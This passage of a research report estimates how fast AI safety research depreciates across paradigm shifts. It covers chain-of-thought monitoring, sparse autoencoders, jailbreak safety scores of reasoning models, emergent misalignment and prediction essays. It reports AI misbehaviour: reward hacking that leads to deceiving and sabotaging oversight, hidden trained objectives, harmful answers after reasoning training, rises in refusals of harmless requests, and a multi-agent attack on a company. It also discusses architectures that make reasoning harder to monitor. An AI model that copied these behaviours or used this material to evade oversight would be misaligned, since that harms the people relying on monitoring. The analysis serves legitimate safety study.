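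Researchers disagreed from the start about whether reinforcement learning would preserve this advantage. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum essay from the end of 2024, argues that a model trained only to predict text has little reason to plan or deceive, and that its reasoning is fairly easy to monitor. Once training rewards only the final result, the text no longer has to reflect how the model reached it. A commenter answered that a system of a given ability is safer if more of its work happens in readable text and less inside the network. He was comparing a modest model that reasons aloud with a stronger model that does not. The essay's author did not accept the comparison, because he would rather developers stayed below a dangerous level of ability.

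Later evidence supports the commenter on one point. METR (2025) gave models clues to the answers and tested whether an automated monitor could tell when they had used them. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for the monitor to notice. Monitoring was also more reliable when the reasoning was more complex. The method therefore works best on hard tasks that require written reasoning, which are often the tasks where oversight matters most.

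The same finding shows that monitoring works because current models need text as a working space. A model that could do the same reasoning internally would not need the text. In July 2025, researchers from several companies and institutes called the ability to monitor reasoning "new and fragile" in the title of a joint paper. Looped models are one candidate for replacing text. They pass their internal state through the same layers several times before producing a word, so their intermediate steps are long lists of numbers instead of sentences.

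By autumn 2026, new architectures that make models' reasoning harder to monitor were no longer a remote possibility. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a September Fortune story about reports that OpenAI's Astra model used a new, more efficient architecture. The reports alarmed safety experts, who worried that the architecture would make models harder to control. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) cites an essay titled "Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought". *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a September result in which deep looped models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting. Reasoning agents still produce a great deal of written reasoning, however.

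If written reasoning did disappear, the loss would affect more than monitoring research. The Hugging Face investigation would have lacked much of its evidence about motives, although the agents' messages to each other would have survived. The audit by Luo and colleagues would be less affected because it can establish intent from actions. In one run, an agent asked for the "verbatim" source of the file it was supposed to write, which was enough to show its intent without access to its reasoning. Monitoring of commands, files and network traffic does not depend on written reasoning either.

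Part of this research's depreciation rate therefore depends on one design choice, whether models reason in text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that monitoring research ages at d = 0.15 a year for ordinary reasons, and that each year there is also a 0.20 chance that leading systems stop reasoning in text, which would make the research worthless. In expectation it depreciates at 0.35, with a half-life of two years. If developers agreed to keep reasoning in text unless they had a strong reason not to, and this halved the risk, the combined rate would be 0.25 and the half-life 2.8 years. The research would then deliver 40% more use over its life, since total use is proportional to 1/d. This potential gain explains why some researchers now work on disclosure rules and on architectures that stay easy to monitor. Developers can influence whether their models reason in text, whereas asking them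 to keep building small game-playing agents could not have preserved the value of the gridworlds. But if a more efficient alternative exists, developers who keep reasoning in text give up that efficiency.

### Sparse autoencoders

Safety research also loses value for reasons unrelated to a new paradigm. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed to separate the mixed responses of individual neurons, are an example.

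A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers x that a language model computes at some point inside its network, and rewrites it as a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero:

f = max(0, W·x + c), x̂ = V·f + b.

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of the entries of f).

The first term makes the reconstruction x̂ accurate, and the second makes f sparse, with λ setting the balance between them. Researchers hope that each entry of f, called a feature, corresponds to one concept that a person can recognise, which would let them read off what the model is representing.

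In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and separately a team at Anthropic, showed that features found this way were much easier to interpret than neurons. By May 2024 Anthropic had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model brought the bridge into nearly every conversation. OpenAI did similar work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released hundreds of autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. For about a year, this was the most prominent method in interpretability.

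Researchers then compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. In January 2025 a Stanford group led by Zhengxuan Wu published AxBench, which tests how well a method can detect a concept inside a model and steer the model with it. Plain prompting steered models best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. The following month Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on 113 classification datasets, including ones with little data or noisy labels, where the method ought to help. They found no consistent advantage over ordinary techniques.

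In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of methods for detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, outperformed classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, especially on kinds of messages missing from the training data. Training new autoencoders on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

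These results came a few months after reasoning models appeared, but the change of paradigm did not cause them. The tests used the same kind of model that researchers had built the autoencoders for, mostly Gemma 2, and the features worked as well as they had in 2024. The autoencoders looked worse because researchers now compared them with linear probes, which outperformed them. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had described linear probes for image classifiers in 2016, before the language-model era.

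Sparse autoencoders are still useful because they can turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of what it should find. In an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, autoencoder features were among the tools that helped teams discover a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Later that year, Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that researchers should use autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Anthropic also used a close relative of the technique to trace how Claude plans a rhyme.

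The fall in standing largely corrected an overestimate, which is different from obsolescence or forgetting. In the equation for the research stock, this correction looks the same as depreciation, even though the research never had the value that was subtracted.

This matters for estimates of how much a paradigm shift destroys. The five older lines of work kept about 37% of their value on average, and attributing the whole loss to the shift assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong in the meantime. If ordinary reassessment removes value at a rate d₀ between shifts, and shifts come every five years, then

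observed share = s · exp(−5·d₀),

where s is the share that survives the shift itself. With d₀ = 0.05, an observed 37% implies that s is about 48%. With d₀ = 0.10 it is 61%. Nobody has measured d₀ for safety research, and one prominent method is not much to go on. But any positive value means that a simple before-and-after comparison blames the shift for losses that would have happened anyway.

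## Experiments that carry a safety method from one kind of model to another

Researchers can separate the effect of a paradigm shift from ordinary reassessment by testing one method on an old and a new kind of model at the same time. Since 2024 they have run many such experiments, mostly on chat models and the reasoning models that developers make from them. When an experiment reports the same score for both, we can calculate a surviving share:

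surviving share = score on the new kind of model / score on the old kind.

If a chat model responds safely to 90 of 100 harmful requests and its reasoning version to 81, the share is 81/90, or 90%, even though the number of harmful responses has nearly doubled, from 10 to 19. The shares below were calculated for this report from published scores.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Some open models let users turn written reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the two settings in the same model. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, gave harmful requests to four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family in both settings and had GPT-4.1 grade the responses. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested three Qwen3 models and GLM-4.5-Air, using different requests and a different automatic judge. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*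 (2026) gives failure rates for two Qwen3 models with no reasoning and with 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning.

| Model | Study | Failures, reasoning off | Failures, reasoning on | Surviving share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Yan and colleagues | 9.8% | 15.7% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | Li and colleagues | 8.8% | 15.6% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* | 7.3% | 16.6% | 90% |
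| Qwen3-32B | Yan and colleagues | 7.6% | 23.1% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | Li and colleagues | 7.0% | 21.9% | 84% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Li and colleagues | 14.9% | 12.3% | 103% |

The studies agree closely where they overlap, even though they used different tests. With four more Qwen3 comparisons from the same papers, the share ranges from 83% to 103% and averages 92%.

Much of the loss is in the reasoning text. Li and colleagues counted a response as harmful if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful. Across their four models, 9.3% of responses were harmful with reasoning off and 16.3% with it on. With reasoning on, only 10.8% of final answers were harmful. The surviving share is therefore 98% for a user who sees only the answer, but anyone can read an open model's reasoning.

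Yan and colleagues traced part of the effect to certain attention heads in Qwen3-4B. With reasoning off, the input still contains an empty slot where the reasoning would go, and these heads give that slot a lot of weight when the model refuses a request. Disabling them weakened refusal more than disabling random heads did. With reasoning on, the slot is full of text. Some of the model's safe behaviour thus seems to depend on a detail of the input format that reasoning changes.

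Li and colleagues also ranked the safety of 32 open models from 13 families by testing them with 56 known techniques for getting around safety training, in 4.6 million calls. The three safest were all reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning makes models safer, which seems to contradict the table.

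The ranking uses each model's worst result across several kinds of attack. Reasoning helps most against the strongest kind, in which the attacker controls how the model's reply begins, because a model that reasons can still recover from a bad start. Under such an attack, GPT-OSS-120B gave no harmful responses on one test with reasoning on, but 35.2% of its responses were harmful with reasoning off. The ranking also reflects differences between developers as much as differences in model design. Google's Gemma-3-27B, an ordinary chat model, made the top five, and Li and colleagues decline to credit any architecture because model families differ in safety data and effort. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off gives better evidence about the effect of reasoning.

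### Adding reasoning to a chat model

Developers often make a reasoning model by further training a chat model that has already had safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 harmful questions to the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct and to reasoning models that other groups had made from it. The chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions, s1.1 to 60.4% and LIMO to 29.5%. Measured by the rate of harmless answers, s1.1 kept 48% of the chat model's safety and LIMO kept 85%. Huang and colleagues also tested a DeepSeek model, which gave harmful answers to 50.7%, but according to Li and colleagues it was made from a version of Qwen without instruction training, which may have had little safety training to lose.

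Even 48% may be too high, because a model with no safety training still answers some harmful questions safely, sometimes just by misunderstanding them. Suppose it did so 30% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration. Safety training would then have added 53 points to the chat model's score but only 10 to s1.1's, so 18% of the gain would have survived.

Safety training is easy to repeat, however. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1 on 1,000 examples of immediate refusals, which took ten minutes on eight graphics processors, and harmful answers fell to 0.8%. But the model's average score on three reasoning tests fell from 63% to 32%, below the original chat model's 41%. Examples that reasoned at length before refusing lowered s1.1's average by only seven points, but they left harmful answers at 31% and did not make LIMO safer. The original model's safe behaviour was mostly lost in s1.1,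 but the technique for producing it still worked, though it greatly reduced reasoning ability. Research value lies mainly in the technique, so the 48% understates how much of the research survived.

Safety techniques designed for reasoning models can make them refuse harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports testing two of these techniques on a small DeepSeek model that had to piece together harmful aims from fragments of a long text. Both techniques helped, though not reliably. The share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one technique and 36.4% with the other.

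The effect on safety also depends on how developers teach a model to reason. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with reasoning models derived from them through reinforcement learning, supervised training (imitating written-out reasoning) or distillation (learning from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model). The table gives surviving shares for ordinary prompts, which were not designed to provoke bad behaviour.

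| Measure | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absence of toxic language | 71% | 83% | 97% |
| Absence of stereotyping | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| Correct moral judgements | 43% | 90% | 89% |

The 43% comes largely from refusals, since the supervised models declined to answer 83% of these moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the chat models. The paper's headline figures look worse than the table, with safety scores falling from 80% to 20% and privacy scores from 78% to 17%. But the headline chart takes different measures from different training routes, and its privacy figure comes from supervised training. Distillation improved privacy on the same test, with distilled models leaking personal data in 5% of cases, compared with 22% for the chat models.

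Distillation can also make a model less safe. Li and colleagues found that after distillation, Llama-3.1-70B's rate of harmful responses under one type of attack rose from 7.9% to 58.6%, which means its rate of harmless responses fell to 45% of what it had been.

Kini and colleagues suspect that safety declines because reasoning training moves a model's behaviour a long way from the original. They measure the movement as

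drift = average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

where y is a response from the reasoning model, and P and Q are the probabilities that the reasoning model and the chat model give it. Drift is a rough guide at best. On ordinary toxicity prompts it was 346 for reinforcement learning and 357 for distillation, but toxicity rose by 14 points after reinforcement learning and by only 3 after distillation. (The drift figures come from the smallest models alone.)

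Yan and colleagues found a more specific cause by controlling the training data. Fine-tuning eight models on worked maths problems raised their rate of harmful responses by about 5 points on average. When the models only had to copy text from problems of the same kind, the rate did not change. Training on solutions that took shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, raised the rate in all eight models, by 15 points on average. Solutions of similar length without the shortcuts lowered it in five of the eight. Developers may therefore keep more of a model's safety by choosing better examples of reasoning.

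Safety methods can also be applied before reasoning training. Tice and colleagues had found that models behave better after training on many synthetic stories about well-behaved AI systems, and worse after training on stories about badly behaved ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this on a model about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about good AI, a second on as many about bad AI, and a third on neither. All three then had the same reasoning training, with no other safety training.

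On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues had found. On tests of realistic chat, the copies trained on the two sets of stories did about equally well, and on one benchmark the copy trained on stories about bad AI behaved better. On tests of agents, the three copies did not differ significantly. The experiment is unusually well controlled because the copies differed in only one respect. It suggests that little of this method's benefit carries over to the tasks that reasoning agents do, although OpenAI tried only one collection of stories and one size of model.

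### Interpretability tools on other architectures

Recurrent models keep only a fixed-size summary of what they have read, called the state. Mamba and RWKV are modern recurrent models that by 2024 predicted text about as well as transformers of the same size. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested whether three tools from transformer research worked on Mamba and RWKV.

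The tuned lens reads a model's provisional prediction of the next word from its intermediate layers. It worked on recurrent models much as it does on transformers, with predictions improving layer by layer. The method requires only that each layer add an update to a running total, as layers in both designs do. It was partly inspired by Alain and Bengio's linear probes for image classifiers, so the underlying idea has now worked on three kinds of network.

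Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. Researchers calculate the vector as

v = (average activation when the model shows the behaviour) − (average activation when it does the opposite).

Paulo and colleagues tried this for seven behaviours, including refusal and wanting to avoid shutdown. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba, 75% of the 0.20 in a transformer with the same pretraining data. But these two changes were in different behaviours, and some behaviours hardly changed in either model. Steering through the recurrent state, which transformers don't have, also worked, so the new design offered a new way to intervene.

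The third tool is meant to detect knowledge that a model does not express. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly when "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They then trained simple probes on the models' activations for easy "Alice" questions and tested whether the probes could identify the right answers to hard "Bob" questions. Scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect result.

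Their main results table contains an apparent copying error. It lists the transformer's average for one probing method as 0.52, which is the method's score on just one of the eleven tasks. The detailed table gives the average as 0.71. With the correction, the eight probing methods average 0.71 on Mamba and 0.67 on the transformer, so Mamba's average is about 105% of the transformer's, and its gain over guessing is about 120% of the transformer's. A related detector for unusual behaviour scored 0.80 on Mamba and 0.83 on the transformer, so Mamba kept 96% of the transformer's raw score and 89% of its gain over guessing.

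*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) comes closer to circuit analysis than the three tools do, with experiments on Mamba-2.8b and a transformer of similar size. The researchers adapted activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find where the model stores a fact. Methods that trace influence through attention did not transfer as easily, because Mamba has no ordinary attention.

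Diffusion language models are further from the usual design. Most language models write from left to right, but these start from a text with many words masked and fill in the gaps. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on diffusion models with the same objective used earlier for transformers. The one new choice was whether to train on the masked positions or the visible ones, and the paper trained a separate version on each.

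Reasoning models are usually still transformers, so these tools should work on them with less change. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a linear probe that uses a reasoning model's internal state at the end of its reasoning to predict accurately whether it will refuse. Yan and colleagues found that the signals for refusing and complying overlapped while Qwen3-4B was still reasoning. The tool works on reasoning models, but researchers have to find out again where in the text to apply it.

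Tools transfer well if they treat a network's activations as vectors to read or shift, and less well if they depend on the parts of a transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, says that circuit methods written for transformers do not apply directly to image classifiers. It also lists basic questions about recurrent models that interpretability work on transformers had not addressed, such as how these models store and update information in their state.

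### Does narrow bad training still spread?

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result at OpenAI by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it also became misaligned well beyond the subject of its training. This is more surprising than the original finding, because a reward is a single number, whereas fine-tuning gives a model whole answers to imitate.

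When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o without safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, but a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own attempts, but the experiment can't test this because both the model and the training method changed. We can't calculate a surviving share either. Misalignment grew during training, and they measured each o3-mini model at the last point before too many of its answers became incoherent, so the reported level depends partly on that cut-off.

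Real reasoning agents are more likely to learn bad habits from flawed coding tasks than from a grader that prefers bad advice. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on reward hacking in real coding tasks, it deceived and sabotaged oversight more, but it did not become broadly misaligned.

To explain the misbehaviour, they also used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after the bad training. Adjusting one feature, which they call a "toxic persona", could cause or suppress it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the approach to four open models and again found features that controlled the effect. Amplifying individual features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in models that had been behaving well. For o3-mini, Wang and colleagues could read the model's written reasoning,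 in which it sometimes took on a "bad boy persona".

The proposed fix for emergent misalignment has held up less well than the finding itself. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned GPT-4o back to zero misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that such rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

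Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that remedies can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, with code making up only 20% of the data. The model then gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual test questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled code. These corrections came within about a year and a half of the original finding and did not result from a change of paradigm, so they are examples of the ordinary reassessment that d₀ represents.

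Closely related models can also differ more than we might expect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. When a prompt resembled the training data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%. In another experiment, training models on data they had generated themselves greatly reduced hidden misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. Researchers who compare only one chat model with one reasoning model could easily mistake such differences for an effect of reasoning.

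### Close relatives

Researchers can run these experiments only when both kinds of model exist and one method works on both. A Qwen3 model uses the same network with reasoning on or off, and Mamba does the same job as a transformer. A 2017 game-playing agent and GPT-3 share neither a network nor a task. A penalty that averages over every state of a small grid can't be computed for a language model, so nobody can publish a ratio comparing its scores on the two.

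This omission raises the published shares. Suppose that, of ten methods developed before a shift, six keep 90% of their performance on the new systems and four cannot run on them at all. The published surviving share would be 90%, but the average over all ten would be 54%. We can therefore learn little from such experiments about how much is lost in a shift as large as the one from learning agents to language models.

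A method can also run perfectly on a new system and matter less there. As a rough formula,

value kept = surviving share × (importance of the task now / importance of the task before).

Qwen3 and GLM models kept an average of 92% of their score for refusing single requests when they began to reason. If such refusals matter half as much for an agent's safety as for a chatbot's, which is only a guess, the research behind them keeps 46% of its value (half of 92%). The experiments provide no evidence about how much these refusals matter for an agent's safety.

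The timing of these studies limits what funders can learn from them. Nearly all the reasoning studies appeared after reasoning models had arrived, too late for funders to choose different research. Paulo and colleagues ran their tests in advance because they thought future systems might have completely new architectures. But they had to guess which architecture would come next, and neither Mamba nor RWKV has become the dominant design since.

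Some of the shares, on the other hand, are too low because researchers applied an old method unchanged or did not apply it again. The 48% is for s1.1, whose makers trained it to reason and then did no further safety training. DeepSeek taught its R1 model to reason and then added a second stage of training for helpfulness and harmlessness. When a small adaptation restores most of a method's performance, the loss to the field is closer to the effort of adapting the method than to the drop in its score.

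## What researchers expect of the next shift

Researchers can't compare how a method works on two kinds of system until both exist. Funders have to decide what to support before then, so they depend on arguments about what the next systems will be like and how much of today's work will apply to them. Safety researchers have argued about this since at least 2016, so some of their expectations can now be checked.

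### Christiano's case for working on familiar systems

In 2016 Paul Christiano urged safety researchers to concentrate on what he called prosaic AGI, artificial general intelligence that people build by giving familiar learning algorithms far more data and computing power, without new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build AGI this way above 10%.

Christiano disputed the claim that nobody can do useful safety work without knowing what powerful AI will look like. He argued that the safety proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as a network's architecture, and that even if they depended on such details completely, not knowing them would reduce the value of the work by only a limited factor. Suppose each possible design needs entirely different safety work, and the most likely design has probability p. Researchers who work only on that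 design will have done the right work with probability p. Knowing the design in advance would raise that probability to 1, making their work at most 1/p times as valuable, or four times if p is a quarter.

The arithmetic is sound, but p is hard to estimate, and people may overrate whichever system is impressing them at the moment.

Christiano also argued that powerful AI is more likely to be prosaic if it comes soon, and he guessed that an hour of safety work matters about ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years. He thought having a concrete system to study would help even if one big change in how people think about AI was still to come. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believed that nobody could make prosaic AGI safe. Christiano replied that strong evidence for this would be valuable because it would change the whole field's priorities.

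He was roughly right about the systems. Language models did come from familiar learning algorithms with far more data and computing power, although he expected reinforcement learning to do most of the training and did not mention pretraining on human text. He was partly right about the research. The formula for learning from preferences carried over unchanged from simulated robots to text, but most of the practical details had to change, and the work on circuits needed new mathematics. Some safety methods evidently depend much more on the details of a system than others do.

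### Gauthier's horses and cars

Jon Gauthier questioned Christiano's reasoning in 2018, after a workshop on AI safety. His example was New York in the 1890s, which relied on over 100,000 horses to move people and freight. Their manure turned to dust, washed into homes and attracted flies that spread typhoid. A city planner could have tried to reduce the number of horses or to find better ways of cleaning up after them. Cars then replaced the horses and ended the manure problem, but they brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which no planner of the horse era could have prepared for.

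A technological shift can remove a problem, as cars did with horse manure. It can also leave a problem in place but make the existing solutions useless. Runaway horses used to injure pedestrians, and cars still do, but airbags and stop lights were not developed from the old ways of controlling horses. Gauthier worried that the same would happen to safety research, and quoted "AI Safety Gridworlds" as an example of work based on the assumption that its lessons would apply to much more powerful systems.

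He listed nine assumptions of the machine learning of his day and predicted that most would be obsolete within decades. The right-hand column below contains a new assessment.

| Assumption in 2018 | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Developers train a system, then deploy it unchanged | Holds |
| Reinforcement learning, with the world modelled as a series of steps | Holds, after several years in the background |
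| Training data come from a fixed source that does not change | Holds for pretraining, less so for reinforcement learning |
| Agents choose from a discrete set of actions | Holds, since language models pick from a fixed list of tokens |
| The designer specifies in advance what each action does | Has fallen, since agents write and run their own commands |
| Systems learn by following gradients (small corrections that reduce error) | Holds |
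| Models have a fixed number of adjustable values | Holds |
| Systems optimise separate tasks or objectives | Weaker, since one model takes almost any request |
| Probability is the framework for learning | Mostly holds, since models learn to predict the next token |

Only one of the nine assumptions has clearly failed in eight years, though Gauthier allowed decades. The first is probably the most at risk now. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the current paradigm as producing models with frozen parameters, and expects a general AI to keep learning from its interactions. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* calls a model that learns from a modest amount of experience the field's holy grail. If models kept learning after release, a developer's pre-release tests would soon stop describing the model in use.

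The list also left out the assumption whose failure mattered most, that an agent starts with no knowledge of human concerns and has to get it from the reward. Most safety researchers who studied learning agents took this for granted in 2018, but pretraining on human text made it false. The omission supports Gauthier's view that shifts are hard to foresee, and he had warned that any such list was "bound to look silly in hindsight". He advised researchers to make sure their solutions would work whether or not a doubtful assumption held, but they can only do that for assumptions they have thought of.

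He was wrong about one problem, specifying rewards at scale, which he claimed would matter only if many of the assumptions held, including at least the second to fifth in the table. The fifth no longer holds, yet the problem has become worse, as documented reward hacking by reasoning agents shows. An agent that writes its own commands can exploit far more loopholes than a gridworld agent, which has only the few actions its designer gave it.

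Some readers of Gauthier's draft suggested that safety research might bring about a paradigm shift. Learning from human preferences came close to doing so. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists it among six landmark discoveries on the way to modern language models. The comparison with cars replacing horses also fails because developers build reasoning agents from pretrained language models, while cars were not built from horses.

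### Wentworth's search for lasting principles

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of alignment, suggested in 2022 that researchers might prepare for a paradigm they cannot predict by looking for results like Emmy Noether's theorem. The theorem, published in 1918, shows that each symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. If the laws are the same everywhere, total momentum never changes, and if they are the same at all times, neither does total energy. Noether's proof for classical physics did not carry over to quantum mechanics, but the principle still holds there and is arguably simpler.

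Wentworth works within today's framework but looks for results simple and general enough to outlast it. He studies abstraction using probability and information theory, although he knows they cannot describe some abstractions, such as addition. He used them to prove that information passed over a long enough distance is either lost completely or preserved almost perfectly, a result he calls the Telephone Theorem. He expects some version of it to survive even if the definitions of information and distance change.

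Wentworth does not try to jump straight to the next paradigm, because there are too many possibilities and known principles help to narrow them down. Einstein, for example, had electrodynamics and the Lorentz transformations to guide him to special relativity. But Wentworth also thinks researchers should not ignore the next paradigm. At the startups where he had worked, the money usually lasted about two years and most of the code about one, so it made sense to spend the first year on things that would still be useful later, such as knowledge of the users. He expected the next paradigm in AI within five years, and reasoning agents arrived in under three.

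To recognise a lasting principle, Wentworth mostly recommends trusting one's instincts, with simplicity and generality as guides. Noether's theorem makes this look easier than it is because we already know the theorem lasted. But the record in AI safety broadly supports him. The linear probe, a very simple and general tool, has worked on image classifiers, transformers and modern recurrent models.

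One of his judgements was too pessimistic. He wrote that Chris Olah's team had restarted from "roughly square zero" when it moved from image networks to transformers. A commenter replied that the team had made fast progress on transformers because it reused ideas such as circuits, and later history fits the commenter's account better.

General work also has drawbacks. It may take years to overtake work tied to current systems, and people can forget it, as may have happened to several theoretical agendas between 2024 and 2025.

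### Whether current systems provide any evidence

A more radical view is that research on today's systems has little bearing on the dangerous ones. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a forum essay from December 2023, argues that the classic worries about AI concern systems that model the world and plot towards goals as people do. It concludes that if studies find no sign of hidden plotting in language models, then language models are not that kind of system, and those worries still apply to whatever replaces them. It compares such studies to studying gorilla brains, which would not help anyone win a moral argument with a human.

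The essay also predicted that developers could make language models a thousand times larger without the models acquiring agency, as long as the training setup stayed the same. It predicted that such models would never make outstanding scientific discoveries on their own, because the limits that made them safe also limited what they could do.

Nobody has tested the prediction about agency exactly as stated, because developers changed the training setup. They added large-scale reinforcement learning, and in July 2026 about 700 agents built on language models attacked an outside company. The essay had warned of something like this, describing a scenario in which developers make a small change to the design, still think of the system as just a language model, and fail to notice that their reasons for thinking it safe no longer apply.

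Experts disagree on the prediction about science. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Panellists who gave high probabilities mostly thought that incremental improvements to current language models would be enough, especially with specialised tools and human help. Those who gave low probabilities often argued that a solution would require an entirely new architecture.

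A reviewer of the essay agreed that facts about one system called AI do not automatically apply to another, but rejected its claims that language models cannot become general, that they are automatically safe, and that they provide almost no relevant evidence, a view the reviewer called "unfair". The reviewer argued that a model that predicts text written by agents could well become agentic, and that the success of one fairly simple algorithm at so many tasks suggests it captures part of what brains do. The reviewer also asked whether a model still counts as a language model after reinforcement learning on its written reasoning, and the essay's predictions depend heavily on the answer.

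The reviewer and the essay's author agree that good behaviour by current systems is weak evidence about the catastrophic case, in which an AI pursues a complex goal, faces situations that nobody can simulate well, and is capable enough to make irreversible mistakes. The theories that predict catastrophe in that case also predict roughly the behaviour we see now.

Evidence that a system fails seems to carry over to new kinds of systems better than evidence that it behaves well. In 2016, a boat-racing agent circled for points instead of finishing the race. It was nothing like a reasoning agent, yet its failure gave researchers an accurate warning about one. If the boat had behaved well, researchers would have learned almost nothing about reasoning agents from it.

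### Running the old experiments again

In 2026 a researcher planning to work on aligning language models asked whether the work would still be useful if the first AI capable of taking over were a different kind of system. The possibilities included systems that learn mostly by updating a memory bank, hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbolic rules, and groups of agents much more capable than any single member. The answer was based on the assumptions that such a system would be at least as capable as current models but not wildly superhuman, and that people could train it to do specific things.

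The researcher expected much of the work to transfer directly. Tests that measure only behaviour, and the software for running them, would work unchanged on any system that can take the tests. Methods that break a network's activity into a few active parts might transfer too, since any general system needs only a little of its knowledge for a given task. Research on written reasoning would transfer least well.

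Most of this fits the experiments on other architectures, where tools that treat activations as vectors transferred fairly easily and circuit methods did not. But a test that still runs on a new system may no longer be useful. Tests of single replies, for example, still run on reasoning agents but have lost most of their value for judging them. The 2026 post adds that a test that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about how a different system behaves.

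Current models may also help to train, monitor and restrain their successors. Alignment research on current models would help indirectly, because a trustworthy language model is a better overseer than one that might sabotage the work. Xiaomi's engineers already use one model to find exploits in the training of another. The researcher concedes that more helpful models would also speed up work on more capable systems.

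Ozzie Gooen doubts that so much transfers. He imagines researchers in the 1960s who have transistors but no computers and try to prepare for cyberattacks by studying how transistors fail. Engineers later dealt with nearly all of those failures in the transistor itself or one level up, and real attacks came from elsewhere. He suggests that future AI disasters may similarly come from systems that combine many models with other software. A commenter replied that serious misalignment is most likely to arise inside the opaque components, and that much of the research should apply to any deep network trained in the usual way. The attack in July 2026 partly supports both views. It needed hundreds of agents working together, but investigators learned why it happened by reading what individual agents had written.

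The 2026 post also suggests that when a new kind of system makes an old finding out of date, AI coding assistants could rerun the experiment on the new system. The depreciation would then be the effort of repeating the work, which may be much less than the original effort.

To see the effect, let s be the share of research that survives a shift as it stands, r the fraction of the rest that researchers can reproduce, and c the cost of reproducing it relative to its original cost. Then

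effective surviving share = s + (1 − s) · r · (1 − c).

The five older lines of work kept about 37% of their value. If researchers could have reproduced half of the remainder with a tenth of the original effort, the effective share would have been 65%. With a shift every five years, that would lower the equivalent depreciation rate from 0.13 to 0.07. In a field growing by 25% a year, the research stock would then be 76% of cumulative effort instead of 64%.

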